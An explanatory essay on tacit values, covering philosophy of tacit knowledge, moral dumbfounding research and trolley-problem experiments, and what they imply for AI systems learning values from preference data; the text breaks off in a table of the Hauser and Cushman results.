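# Learning values that people act on but cannot state

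## What is a value that a person acts on but cannot state?

A tacit value shapes a person's judgements or choices even though the person cannot state it. Psychologists have studied such values through judgements that people make and then fail to defend. Philosophers came to them through an older question, whether everything a person knows can be put into sentences. These values also matter in practice because people now hand decisions to software. An assistant that acts for someone has to learn what that person cares about from what they say and do.

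Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The assistant finds one that is forty euros cheaper than the next but has a twenty-hour layover, and she rejects it. She did want a low fare, but she also cared about not losing a day. She had never mentioned this because she had never before considered a flight that would make her lose one.

Everyday speech mixes up values, preferences, verdicts and reasons, which are distinct in this case. A *value* is something a person cares about that guides judgements and choices across many situations. The traveller's care for her time will also affect her choice of job or where to live. A *preference* is narrower and ranks some options above others, as when she would rather pay forty euros more than spend a night on an airport bench. That preference could come from valuing her time, her sleep or her safety, and someone who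 knows only the preference cannot tell which. A *verdict* is a judgement on one case, such as her "no". A *reason* is a general consideration or principle that a person offers to explain a judgement or choice, such as "I don't like to waste a day travelling". Her verdict came at once, but the reason may take longer, and for some values it may not come at all.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, said that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this tacit knowledge. His plainest examples were bodily skills. A swimmer can stay afloat without being able to say how. A person can even have tacit knowledge while believing a false account of it. Polanyi (1962) remarked in *Tacit Knowing* that a swimmer may be quite mistaken about how she stays afloat and still swim. He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense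 syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on many small cues while they attend to the whole that the cues make up, and that they lose track of the whole if they turn their attention to the cues. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

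Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that something is the case. He described a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle thought the same was true of conduct. People follow etiquette as they follow grammar, without thinking of the rules, and a person might know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, because advice takes extra abilities, including the ability to abstract and to express.

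Ryle would have disliked some uses of the word "tacit", though. He attacked the idea that an ordinary decent person knows the rules of right conduct "implicitly". He called it a shuffle, because it still assumes that the person consults truths while admitting that nobody can observe this happening. If he was right, a tacit value is a way of responding to situations, and a sentence that states it is somebody's description of those responses. Otherwise, the person may in some sense already have the sentence in mind, and the right question could bring it out. Philosophers have not settled this. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to a 2001 account in which Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson took the side Ryle had attacked.

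Grammar gives a clear everyday example. An English speaker will reliably accept "Which book did you say that Tom bought?" and reject "Which book did you meet the man who bought?", but hardly anyone can state the rule that the second sentence breaks. A linguist would say, roughly, that the question word cannot stand for something inside a clause that describes a noun, as "who bought" describes "the man" here.

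It is unclear whether a speaker knows the rule or her speech merely fits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates this doubt with the example of a cyclist. Physicists have equations that describe how a cyclist takes a corner, but nobody supposes that the cyclist must know them. The same doubt applies to values. If a man's bookings are all for aisle seats, he may love aisle seats, or the airline's website may assign them by default.

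The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed that if a speaker hears a rule of grammar stated clearly and recognises it "from the inside" as the one she was following all along, that is good evidence that she knew it. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could often do this, because the rules of grammar are so technical. People may recognise their values more easily, since most already have the concepts of fairness or privacy. But people can also accept a description because it flatters them, so recognition alone seems too weak a test.

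A case from laser research suggests a firmer criterion. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. One wire in it, the top lead, had to be short. Scientists who copied a working design built in a short lead without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a paper on Collins's theory, objects to calling this tacit knowledge, because the scientists were only copying and were not sensitive to the lead's length. By the same reasoning, a person holds a tacit value only if her judgements would change when the thing she cares about changes. The traveller stops objecting if the layover is cut to two hours. If the man on the aisle is given a free choice of seat, he may show that he never minded where he sat.

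### How strong is the claim?

"Cannot state" can mean several things. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether the knower cannot tell at the moment or cannot ever tell. After Polanyi, Collins graded tacit knowledge as weak, medium or strong by how hard it is to make explicit. For values, we need to distinguish three claims.

The mildest reason a person cannot state a value is that nobody has yet put it into words. This is true of the traveller, whose value would have been revealed by one question ("Would you mind a long layover?").

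A stronger claim is that the holder cannot state the value, although an observer could. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) described a kind person who reliably sees what kindness calls for but need not have the concept of kindness. He thinks of each kind act as "the thing to do", and may think of his fair or brave acts in the same way. A more articulate onlooker is needed to sort the acts into kind, fair and brave ones. Polanyi allowed for something similar in skills, where motion studies can identify muscular acts that the performer could not have named.

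The strongest claim is that the value is uncodifiable, meaning that no one could state it in a finite set of rules. McDowell held this about any reasonably adult moral outlook. He thought that however subtle the rules were, there would eventually be a case where applying them mechanically would seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

McDowell argued that the demand for a formula in ethics, the idea that anyone who acts consistently must be guided by one, rests on a prejudice about what rationality is. He used an example from Wittgenstein in which a pupil continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. Up to 1000, everything the pupil did, and everything he would have said about it ("I'm adding 2 each time"), fitted the rule as his teacher understood it. So even where a formula exists, a person's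 grasp of it is not a mechanism that guarantees the next step.

Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His particularism, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, starts from the claim that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. That an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy suggests that what an experienced judge knows resembles what a speaker knows about the word "and". The speaker can handle both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although no core meaning links her uses of the word.

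Generalists, who think that moral judgement rests on principles, can fairly reply that people must be tracking regularities when they judge an act from its ordinary features, and that principles specify regularities. These principles do not have to be absolute. "Breaking a promise counts against an act" allows that one ought to break some promises. Such principles can account for many of the difficult cases McDowell had in mind. They do less well with Dancy's cases, in which the same feature counts in favour of one act and against another.

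Experiments are unlikely to settle the strongest claim, that no list of rules could capture some values, because a researcher who fails to find the rule behind someone's verdicts has shown only that the rule is hard to find. If the claim is true, nobody can write such a value down as a code, but a learner might still acquire it from examples. Children learn the word "and" this way, and presumably a good deal of kindness too.

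### What a person can still say

*Self-report* is anything a person says about their own values, including reasons, verdicts, and stories about their life, such as why they left a job or an apology they never made and still think about. Someone who cannot give a reason can often still give a verdict or tell a story. Native speakers routinely judge whether a sentence sounds right without citing a rule. Similarly, when a psychologist's story describes a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex and come to no harm, many people say the act was wrong but cannot explain why.

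To give a reason, a speaker has to compare many cases, find what they share and put it into words, which takes the abilities that Ryle listed as extras. Giving a verdict only requires responding to the case at hand. Telling a story requires memory, and the story can convey a value that the teller never names. Suppose a woman describes, ten years later, the afternoon she missed her daughter's recital for a meeting that came to nothing. If asked directly for her values, she might have said "family, I suppose", but from the story her listener learns something about what she cares about.

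People can argue about a case without appealing to principles. Two people who disagree can each bring up another case, simpler or better known, and point out how some feature matters there. Dancy thinks moral argument ordinarily works this way when it goes well.

What people can tell us also depends on how we ask, as Polanyi's remarks on faces show. Almost nobody can describe a familiar face well enough to distinguish it from a million others. The British police in Polanyi's time therefore had witnesses build a likeness by choosing from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others. Yet a witness who fails to recognise a man in a photograph may still pick him out at an identification parade. Claus Fuchs hesitated over still pictures of Gold, a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only from a film of him walking. Like a still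 picture, a one-line description of a layover may omit too much, such as the cold terminal at three in the morning, and a traveller who says "that's fine" to the description may dislike the layover itself.

Verdicts and stories can still be inaccurate, because people leave things out of their stories and sometimes give the verdict they think the listener wants. But a person's failure to give a reason is poor evidence that they lack the value.

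### Words, choices and the ground between them

A learner can use observed choices as well as self-report. Economists call a preference that a person describes in words a *stated preference*, and one that an observer infers from their choices a *revealed preference*. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in computer science, builds on revealed preference by looking for goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. Choices are an appealing source of evidence about tacit values because choosing requires no words, but they can mislead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that circumstances may constrain what people do, or that people may be trading one value off against another. If the traveller took an overnight bus last year because she was broke, that choice is weak evidence that she does not mind losing sleep.

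A hypothetical choice in a survey has features of both a real choice and a self-report. For example, a researcher might ask the traveller whether she would book a flight at 120 euros with the long layover or one at 160 without it. Her answer resembles a real choice because she picks from fixed options and doesn't have to give a reason. But she doesn't pay for the flight or spend a night in the airport, so her answer is also a report of what she expects she would do.

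Much of the data used to train today's chatbots falls somewhere between what people say they value and what they act on. Developers show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers like the ones raters pick. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the economists' theory of revealed preference. But the rater usually doesn't have to live with either answer, so her pick looks more like a verdict or a survey reply than a purchase.

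The same review shows that researchers rarely address such distinctions. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and researchers in the field often name human values as their target. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, 9% used principles in place of values, and nine in ten treated values as measurable.

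The reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of the time, so the 79% figure is uncertain. They agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Papers that build on those works will naturally talk about preferences, so the share of papers that do so across the whole field may well be lower. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also found that some papers did not define value alignment, and that the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow.

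Treating preferences as values matters most when the values are tacit. A developer who does this will consider a system aligned once it predicts which answers raters pick, and will have no separate check for things the raters care about that didn't affect their choices between the paired answers. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions acknowledged this limit. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, they wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

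## What does moral dumbfounding show?

A developer could ask raters to explain their answers to learn what they care about beyond the answers themselves. For some judgements, this does not work. The person offers a reason, drops it when someone shows that it does not apply, tries another, and ends by saying that she just knows. Psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*, keeping a moral judgement while being unable to give a reason for it. Whether this is good evidence of a tacit value depends on why the person could not give a reason, and psychologists disagree about why.

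### The interviews in Virginia

In 2000 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. They never published the study in a journal, yet most later work on moral dumbfounding goes back to it. An interviewer told each student three stories and asked whether the people in them had done anything wrong.

In one story, the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug to save his wife. Haidt and his colleagues expected students to reason about this in the ordinary way, because there are arguments on both sides. In the other two stories, someone breaks a taboo and nobody is harmed. In one, Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who have sex, are on holiday in France. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark uses a condom too. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep the night as a secret that brings them closer.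 In the last story, a research assistant in a pathology lab takes home flesh from a body that the lab is about to discard, cooks it and eats it.

The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) re-examine the study in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. They describe two further tests in which the students had to do something rather than judge. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice and invited the student to drink. In the other, the experimenter asked the student to sign away their soul, effective when they died.

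Whenever a student condemned an act, the interviewer played devil's advocate. If the student said that Julie and Mark might have deformed babies, the interviewer pointed out that they had used contraception. If the student thought that the two would suffer for it, the interviewer replied that nobody had been harmed. If the student called the act disgusting, the interviewer said that this did not make it wrong. Students frowned, fidgeted and laughed nervously as they gave up one argument after another, and many finally said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

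Few of the students changed their verdicts. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), who criticise the study in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20% of the students said at the start that the siblings' act was OK, and 32% said so at the end. That means about four of the 31 students changed their minds and about 21 still condemned the act.

### What Haidt concluded

In a 2001 paper, Haidt used these interviews to support his *social intuitionist model*. According to the model, a moral verdict usually comes from an intuition, which appears in a person's mind suddenly, along with a feeling of liking or dislike, and without any awareness of having weighed anything up. She reasons later, if she needs to, to defend the verdict she has already reached. Haidt described a dumbfounded person as searching for another reason and being surprised to find none.

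Haidt disagreed with rationalists such as Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought people reach moral verdicts by reasoning from principles. If that were so, Haidt argued, a student who could no longer defend any of their reasons should have given up the verdict too. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reject much of Haidt's later work, but they grant in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that such research helped shift the field's focus from reasoning towards intuition.

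The philosopher Jesse Prinz went further than Haidt's data, concluding that people's basic values are sentiments instilled by their upbringing, with no reasons underneath. In *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?*, a philosophy lecturer objects that this overlooks the Heinz story. Haidt and his colleagues had designed the study as a comparison, and the students' verdicts on Heinz did fit their reasoning. The lecturer therefore concludes only that some moral verdicts do not come from reasoning from principles the person knows.

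The students failed to give a reason that the interviewer would accept, and Haidt inferred from this that they had none.

### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman and colleagues illustrate their doubts about this step with an example. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her colleague Bernie gives her a tin without the dolphin-free label and explains that this species of tuna never swims with dolphins. Cassie understands the argument but still refuses the tin. She may doubt Bernie's research or have a private rule against taking presents from colleagues, and Bernie would have to check for such reasons before calling her refusal groundless. Haidt's interviewer had not checked whether the students believed that Julie and Mark would come to no harm, or whether they thought incest was wrong even when harmless.

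So Royzman and colleagues gave the story to 24 students and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of it were. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20).

Next they repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. These students could pick reasons from a printed list and add their own. The list included both that the act *will* harm the siblings emotionally and that it *could have* harmed them. The interviewer then read a speech that ended by assuring the students that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard it changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students picked from the list fell from two to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15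 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so Haidt would have counted them as dumbfounded.

The interviewer then asked the students whether they could believe the act would have no bad consequences, and all 21 said no. Seventeen had withdrawn reasons they evidently still believed. When the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Six could not explain why they had, and most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

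Some students had even withdrawn reasons that the speech did not address. People can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely for taking a risk, and they can condemn Julie and Mark on the same grounds if the act could have hurt them. Ten students had also said that incest breaks a moral rule, an objection that does not depend on harm, but seven of them later declared that they had no strong reason.

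Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester to count those who really had no reason for their verdict. In the first survey, the students gave their verdict on Julie and Mark. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed the act was harmless. They also chose whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt or wrong regardless. Fourteen students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts of this kind are acceptable, but four of them had answered that the act was not OK.

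The researchers interviewed the four and pointed out the conflict. One woman withdrew her verdict, and another gave up her principle. One man explained that he had only meant to report what people generally think. The other man stood by his verdict and could not, or would not, resolve the conflict. The interviews brought the count down from 4 in 53 to 1 in 53.

The same surveys are evidence against the idea that a flash of disgust produced the verdicts. Students who felt more disgust condemned the act more often, but disgust no longer made a significant difference once the researchers accounted for whether a student believed that the siblings' relationship would survive.

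Other psychologists have tested whether people condemn such acts because they consider them risky. They gave 238 American adults two taboo stories, the one about Julie and Mark, who were now first cousins, and the one about the assistant who ate human flesh. They asked how likely it was that each act could have done harm and how wrong it was. People who thought an act riskier also tended to think it more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the assistant (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With four new stories and 200 other people, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63.

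In their last experiment, half of 636 people read about three ways the act could have done harm, such as a failure of the contraception. The other half read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland. On a wrongness scale from 1 to 7, people who read about harms rated the cousins' act 5.04 on average, compared with 4.57 in the other half. For the research assistant's meal, the average ratings were 6.46 and 6.11.

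Those differences are small, and people condemned both acts without any prompting about harm. So thinking about risk can strengthen a verdict slightly, but we can't infer from this where the verdict came from. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because people who already think an act is wrong may expect it to end badly. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their own students may have reasoned this way, but reply that the students still sincerely believed in the harm, and so had a reason to give.

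People also disagree about what counts as harm. Gray and colleagues describe interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder in which Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. Residents of Chicago saw nothing immoral in this. The Brahmins believed that eating the chicken kept the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, although they also spoke of pollution. Gray and colleagues argue that moral concerns about purity generally rest on perceptions of harm, and that culture shapes those perceptions. If so, an interviewer who tells participants that a story is harmless may be contradicting the belief that led them to condemn it.

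### Accepting a reason without having acted on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues answered the rationalists in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), using an example of two bored friends. Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that the place will be packed because there is a surfing competition on. Pat says, "Yeah, exactly!", but the crowd played no part in the decision. In the same way, when a researcher suggests that breaking a moral norm is always wrong, a student may agree without having thought of this before.

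They also object to how Royzman and colleagues reduced four cases to one. The interviewers pressed the four students to be consistent by pointing out their contradictions. This is also a form of social pressure, which Royzman and colleagues had blamed for Haidt's result. One genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding happens, even though 1 in 53 does not differ significantly from zero, as Royzman and colleagues had stressed.

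In their first study, McHugh and colleagues had 110 people fill in a questionnaire on a computer. The participants chose between the two principles about breaking norms, read about Julie and Mark, gave a verdict and typed their reason. After reading counterarguments, they had to pick one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Twenty (18%) said it was wrong but they could not think of a reason.

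The researchers then applied the 2015 rule, which excluded everyone who accepted either the harm principle or the norm principle when asked. That left 14 people, none of whom were dumbfounded. Their own rule excluded only people who had also written the principle down without prompting. That left 52 people, eight of whom were dumbfounded.

To show that their rule was better, they looked at the 22 people who saw nothing wrong in what Julie and Mark did. Twelve of them had accepted a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemn the act, yet they did not condemn it. Accepting a principle is therefore poor evidence that it drives a person's verdicts. Their own rule excluded only one of the 22.

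This is a good argument against the 2015 rule, though it slightly overstates how confused people are. Someone can doubt that the siblings' relationship would survive and still think it is acceptable for two adults to take that risk.

The newer rule is also biased, in a way that matters a great deal for tacit values. It treats a reason as having played no part if the person did not write it down. No one was dumbfounded among the 14 people who accepted neither principle, so all eight dumbfounded people had accepted a principle when the researchers offered it, although they had not written it down themselves. The study cannot show whether they were like Pat, agreeing with a principle that had not influenced them, or whether the principle had guided them all along and they recognised it when they saw it.

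A larger study by the same team, with 502 people online, makes it harder to dismiss dumbfounding altogether. Applying the 2015 rule left 84 people, of whom nine were dumbfounded. Applying the rule from the first study left 294, of whom 52 were dumbfounded. Nine in 502 is 1.8%, about the same as the 1 in 53 that Royzman and colleagues ended up with. No interviewer was present in this study.

To test whether people apply the harm principle elsewhere, McHugh and colleagues also asked 111 people about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. Only one person condemned all of these. McHugh and colleagues concluded that a general principle against risking harm probably does not explain people's verdicts on incest. But a person can accept a broken nose in boxing and still object to anything that might break up a family, and the researchers allow that narrower principles of this kind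 may exist.

The two teams also disagree about people who say "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". McHugh and colleagues think these people have only repeated their intuition. When Royzman and colleagues asked six students to say more, all six explained that incest is against the rules and that Julie and Mark had committed it. Their explanation is general enough to count as a reason, because it covers other siblings too. A listener can learn from it what else the students would condemn, but not what they think is bad about incest.

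### Dumbfounding outside the West

Almost all the early participants were Western. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offered the same three answers to people in or from China, India, and a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries. They used the Heinz, incest and cannibalism stories and added a trolley case, in which a character pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. For the last group, they replaced incest and cannibalism with two milder stories. In one, a man breaks a promise he made to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. In the other, a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

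The table gives the share of each sample who answered that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason.

| Story | China (42 people) | India (181 people) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Incest | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Broken promise | not used | not used | 9% |
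| Eaten dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| At least one story | 50% | 49% | 39% |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. The figures for the last group are slightly too low because the total includes people who skipped a story.

The samples are not typical of their countries, since nearly everyone was a student, a graduate or a contact of one, and the second and third groups answered in English. The researchers also counted everyone who admitted having no reason as dumbfounded, without the checks for unspoken reasons that McHugh's team had used in 2020. A rationalist can therefore object, as Royzman and colleagues did to Haidt's figures, that some of these people may have had reasons the researchers did not detect.

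Still, the figures undermine the original design's contrast between stories people can reason about and stories that dumbfound them. Haidt and his colleagues used Heinz as the story people could reason about, but here it dumbfounded between 11% and 19% of people. In India, the trolley case, which researchers more often use to look for unstated rules, produced more dumbfounding than incest did. It seems better to ask how often a story leaves people without reasons than to sort stories into two groups.

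### Learning a verdict without a reason

In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) propose an account of learning that could explain how someone comes to hold a firm verdict without a reason for it. On their account, people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn to sort anything else. A frequent traveller knows at once what belongs in a suitcase because she has packed so many. Likewise, each time a person treats an act as wrong, she gets quicker at doing so, until the verdict comes automatically.

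A person can learn something about right and wrong without calling an act wrong. In an example from McHugh and colleagues, a coworker called Sam starts repeating something that another coworker said in confidence. The listener feels uncomfortable, changes the subject, and decides not to tell Sam anything sensitive in future. She has learned something about betraying confidences, although nobody has said that it is wrong or why.

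People hear arguments about most wrongs, so they learn reasons along with verdicts, but they avoid discussing taboos. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, without debate. Someone who has met the subject only in this way has often condemned incest without ever explaining why.

On this account, people form principles after judging particular cases. A person who has often treated hitting and kicking as wrong may eventually group them as causing harm. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people's values may be broad groupings like this, with no underlying set of rules. This is close to Ryle's view that a rule of conduct describes how a person already responds. McHugh and colleagues also point out that dumbfounding has parallels outside morality. People who had to decide whether an imaginary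 creature was a cat struggled in much the same way to explain their decisions.

If the verdict is a habit and the reason takes work, a distracted person should find it harder to give a reason but just as easy to give a verdict. McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding* (2018), using the Julie and Mark story in four experiments. In the first, half of the 66 participants had to keep a string of eight letters and numbers in mind. Of these, 36% said they could give a reason for condemning the act, against 64% of the rest. They were no more likely to be dumbfounded, but more of them said there was nothing wrong with the act (45% against 15%).

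The third experiment tested 129 people online, using patterns of dots as the memory task. Again, fewer of the distracted people said they had a reason (53% against 67%), but this time more of them gave dumbfounded answers (25% against 8%). The second and fourth experiments found no significant effect. In the second, the comparison group also had a memory task, and in the fourth, a separate check suggested that the task had not distracted people enough.

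In all four experiments, the distracted people's initial verdicts were about the same as everyone else's, as one would expect if verdicts come more easily than reasons. However, McHugh and colleagues did not consider the results strong evidence for their explanation. The first experiment also suggests that some people who cannot find a reason give up the verdict instead of defending it.

The idea that people learn to sort acts into categories correctly predicted that dumbfounding would turn up in other countries and with other stories. This is a weak test, because Haidt could have predicted the same. The trolley result from India also fits this idea a little poorly, since people talk about killing far more than about incest. A stronger test would be to ask people how often they had discussed a subject and see whether those who had discussed it least were most often dumbfounded by it.

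### Why the reasons run out

A dumbfounded person may have no reason for her judgment, a reason that the interviewer has ruled out, or a reason that she cannot put into words. Anyone trying to learn her values from what she says would need to respond differently in each case.

Students in Royzman's study provided direct evidence that interviewers rule reasons out. They withdrew reasons they still believed, and admitted this when asked. Questionnaires don't remove the problem. McHugh's team asked people online a question that began by stating that Julie and Mark's behaviour "did not harm anyone", so anyone who doubted this had to contradict the researchers to say so.

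An AI assistant should therefore avoid arguing with someone while it is trying to learn what they value. Suppose a woman refuses to share her medical records with a research company, and the assistant assures her that the company will remove her name. She may stop objecting because she has nothing polite left to say. The assistant would learn more by asking whether she believes the assurance and what she thinks would happen if she agreed.

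Astuti and Bloch argue that people can have a concern they cannot voice. They have spent long periods in villages in Madagascar, where people believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. When the anthropologists asked why, the villagers gave many answers, none of which satisfied either side. Astuti and Bloch think the villagers were imagining a society that allowed incest, in which the family roles that hold their lives together would no longer mean anything. Questions about one couple do not address that worry. They suggest that the Virginia students may have had a similar worry, which would explain why talk of contraception did not change their minds. This is an interpretation, and they did not test it on students.

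Researchers can look for a concern of this kind without asking the person to name it, by changing the case and seeing whether her verdict changes. Astuti and Bloch told a couple of their Malagasy acquaintances about a brother and sister who are separated at birth, meet as adults without knowing that they are related, and have sex. They said the siblings were not to blame, but that misfortune would still fall on the siblings' children and families. Changing the story in this way separated two concerns that a direct question had left mixed together, one about who was at fault and the other about what incest does to a community.

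A learner can collect verdicts on cases that differ in one respect, and it can suggest possible reasons to see which ones the person recognises. But 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with Julie and Mark's behaviour had accepted a principle meant to condemn it, so a person's agreement with a suggested reason should count for little until that reason also predicts their verdicts.

The evidence that some people have no reason is weaker. In the study of 502 people, 1.8% were dumbfounded and accepted neither the harm principle nor the norm principle. When McHugh and colleagues counted a principle as a person's reason only if the person had also volunteered it and, for harm, applied it consistently, the figure rose to 14%. The true figure for this story depends on how many people were like Pat and how many had another reason the researchers did not ask about.

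Pressing a dumbfounded person to explain her verdict is likely to mislead a learner. She may make up an explanation, as people do in experiments on confabulation, and a learner that generalised from it would get her next verdict wrong. Her verdict itself may not be settled. One of Royzman's four interviewees gave up hers when she saw that it clashed with a principle she accepted. A learner should therefore record such a verdict as a judgement on that case only, and be ready for her to revise it.

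In each of these situations the person can still say what she thinks of the case. Even the answer that researchers count as dumbfounded begins with "It's wrong". People also hold on to their verdicts much better than their reasons. Royzman's students dropped most of their reasons within one interview, but none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. In the study of 502 people, 42 changed their verdict after reading the counterarguments, and only seven of those switched sides. A learner that considered only reasons would miss this evidence. But one verdict does not show which other cases the person would judge the same way. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark may or may not condemn two cousins, or step-siblings who met at fifteen, so the learner would have to ask.

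## Do people follow rules they cannot put into words?

Psychologists at Harvard compared people's verdicts on pairs of stories that differ in only one respect, to find out what the verdicts depend on. They then asked the same people to explain their verdicts.

### Evan, Jeff, Dennis and Frank

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, presented 32 short stories to website visitors. In one, a boxcar is rolling towards five people. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path. The boxcar will hit the man and slow down, and the five will live. Three other stories each change one detail of this one.

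A man is about to fall off a bridge, and Jeff does not use a lever that would stop the fall. Evan causes the same harm by acting. People who judge Evan more harshly than Jeff are following the *action principle*, that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.

Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track. The lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar will hit him, but his death does nothing to help the five. People who judge Evan more harshly than Dennis are following the *intention principle*, which holds that harm is worse when someone intends it as a means to a goal than when they only foresee it as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.

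Frank has no lever and pushes the man off the bridge himself. People who judge Frank more harshly than Evan are following the *contact principle*, that harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

The 332 participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Evan's act 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points lower than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's act 1.07 points lower than Evan's. The researchers tested 18 such pairs, six for each principle, with scenarios involving ponds, speedboats and burning buildings as well as boxcars. In 17 of the pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction.

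Next, participants saw up to five of the pairs on which their own ratings had followed a principle, and had to justify the difference. The researchers accepted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the two stories that could account for the ratings. By this standard, 81% of the justifications for action pairs were sufficient, 60% of those for contact pairs, and only 32% of those for intention pairs. (These are shares of 526 justifications. One person could supply several, so they are not shares of people.)

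In 22% of the justifications for intention pairs, the participant admitted to being unsure how to justify the ratings, and in 17% the participant denied that the two acts differed morally, despite having just rated them differently. In another 29%, the participant blamed a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, or brought in facts that were not in the story. Some of those people may really have slipped, but participants made such excuses about half as often after judging action pairs, even though some of the same stories appeared in both kinds of pair. Cushman and colleagues concluded that some of the excuses were confabulations, sincere but false explanations that people gave because they had no better one.

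With the contact principle, by contrast, most people could say that Frank had touched the man and Evan had not, but some then rejected the distinction. One participant wrote that they had been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. So people can discover the rule behind their own judgments and decide it is a bad one.

This test requires less than Haidt's interviews, in which participants had to explain *why* it was wrong for Julie and Mark to have sex. Here a participant could pass by saying "he did it, and the other man only let it happen", even if she had no idea why doing is worse than letting happen. Failing to name the difference, with both stories on the screen, is a more basic failure than being unable to explain why it matters. Passing is weaker evidence of conscious reasoning, since a participant may have spotted the difference only when she had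 to compare the two stories. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

### Ned and Oscar

A second study from the same laboratory isolated the intention principle more strictly. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to the website, who came from 120 countries but were mostly American. The table shows the share of people who called the act permissible in four of the stories. In all four, a train will kill five people if no one acts.

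| Story | Physical contact? | Creates a new threat? | Uses the death as a means? | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a track where one person stands | No | No | No | 89% |
| Frank shoves a large man off a bridge to stop the train | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Ned turns the train onto a track where a heavy man will slow it | No | No | Yes | 56% |
| Oscar turns the train onto a track where a heavy object will slow it, but a man stands in front of the object | No | No | No | 72% |

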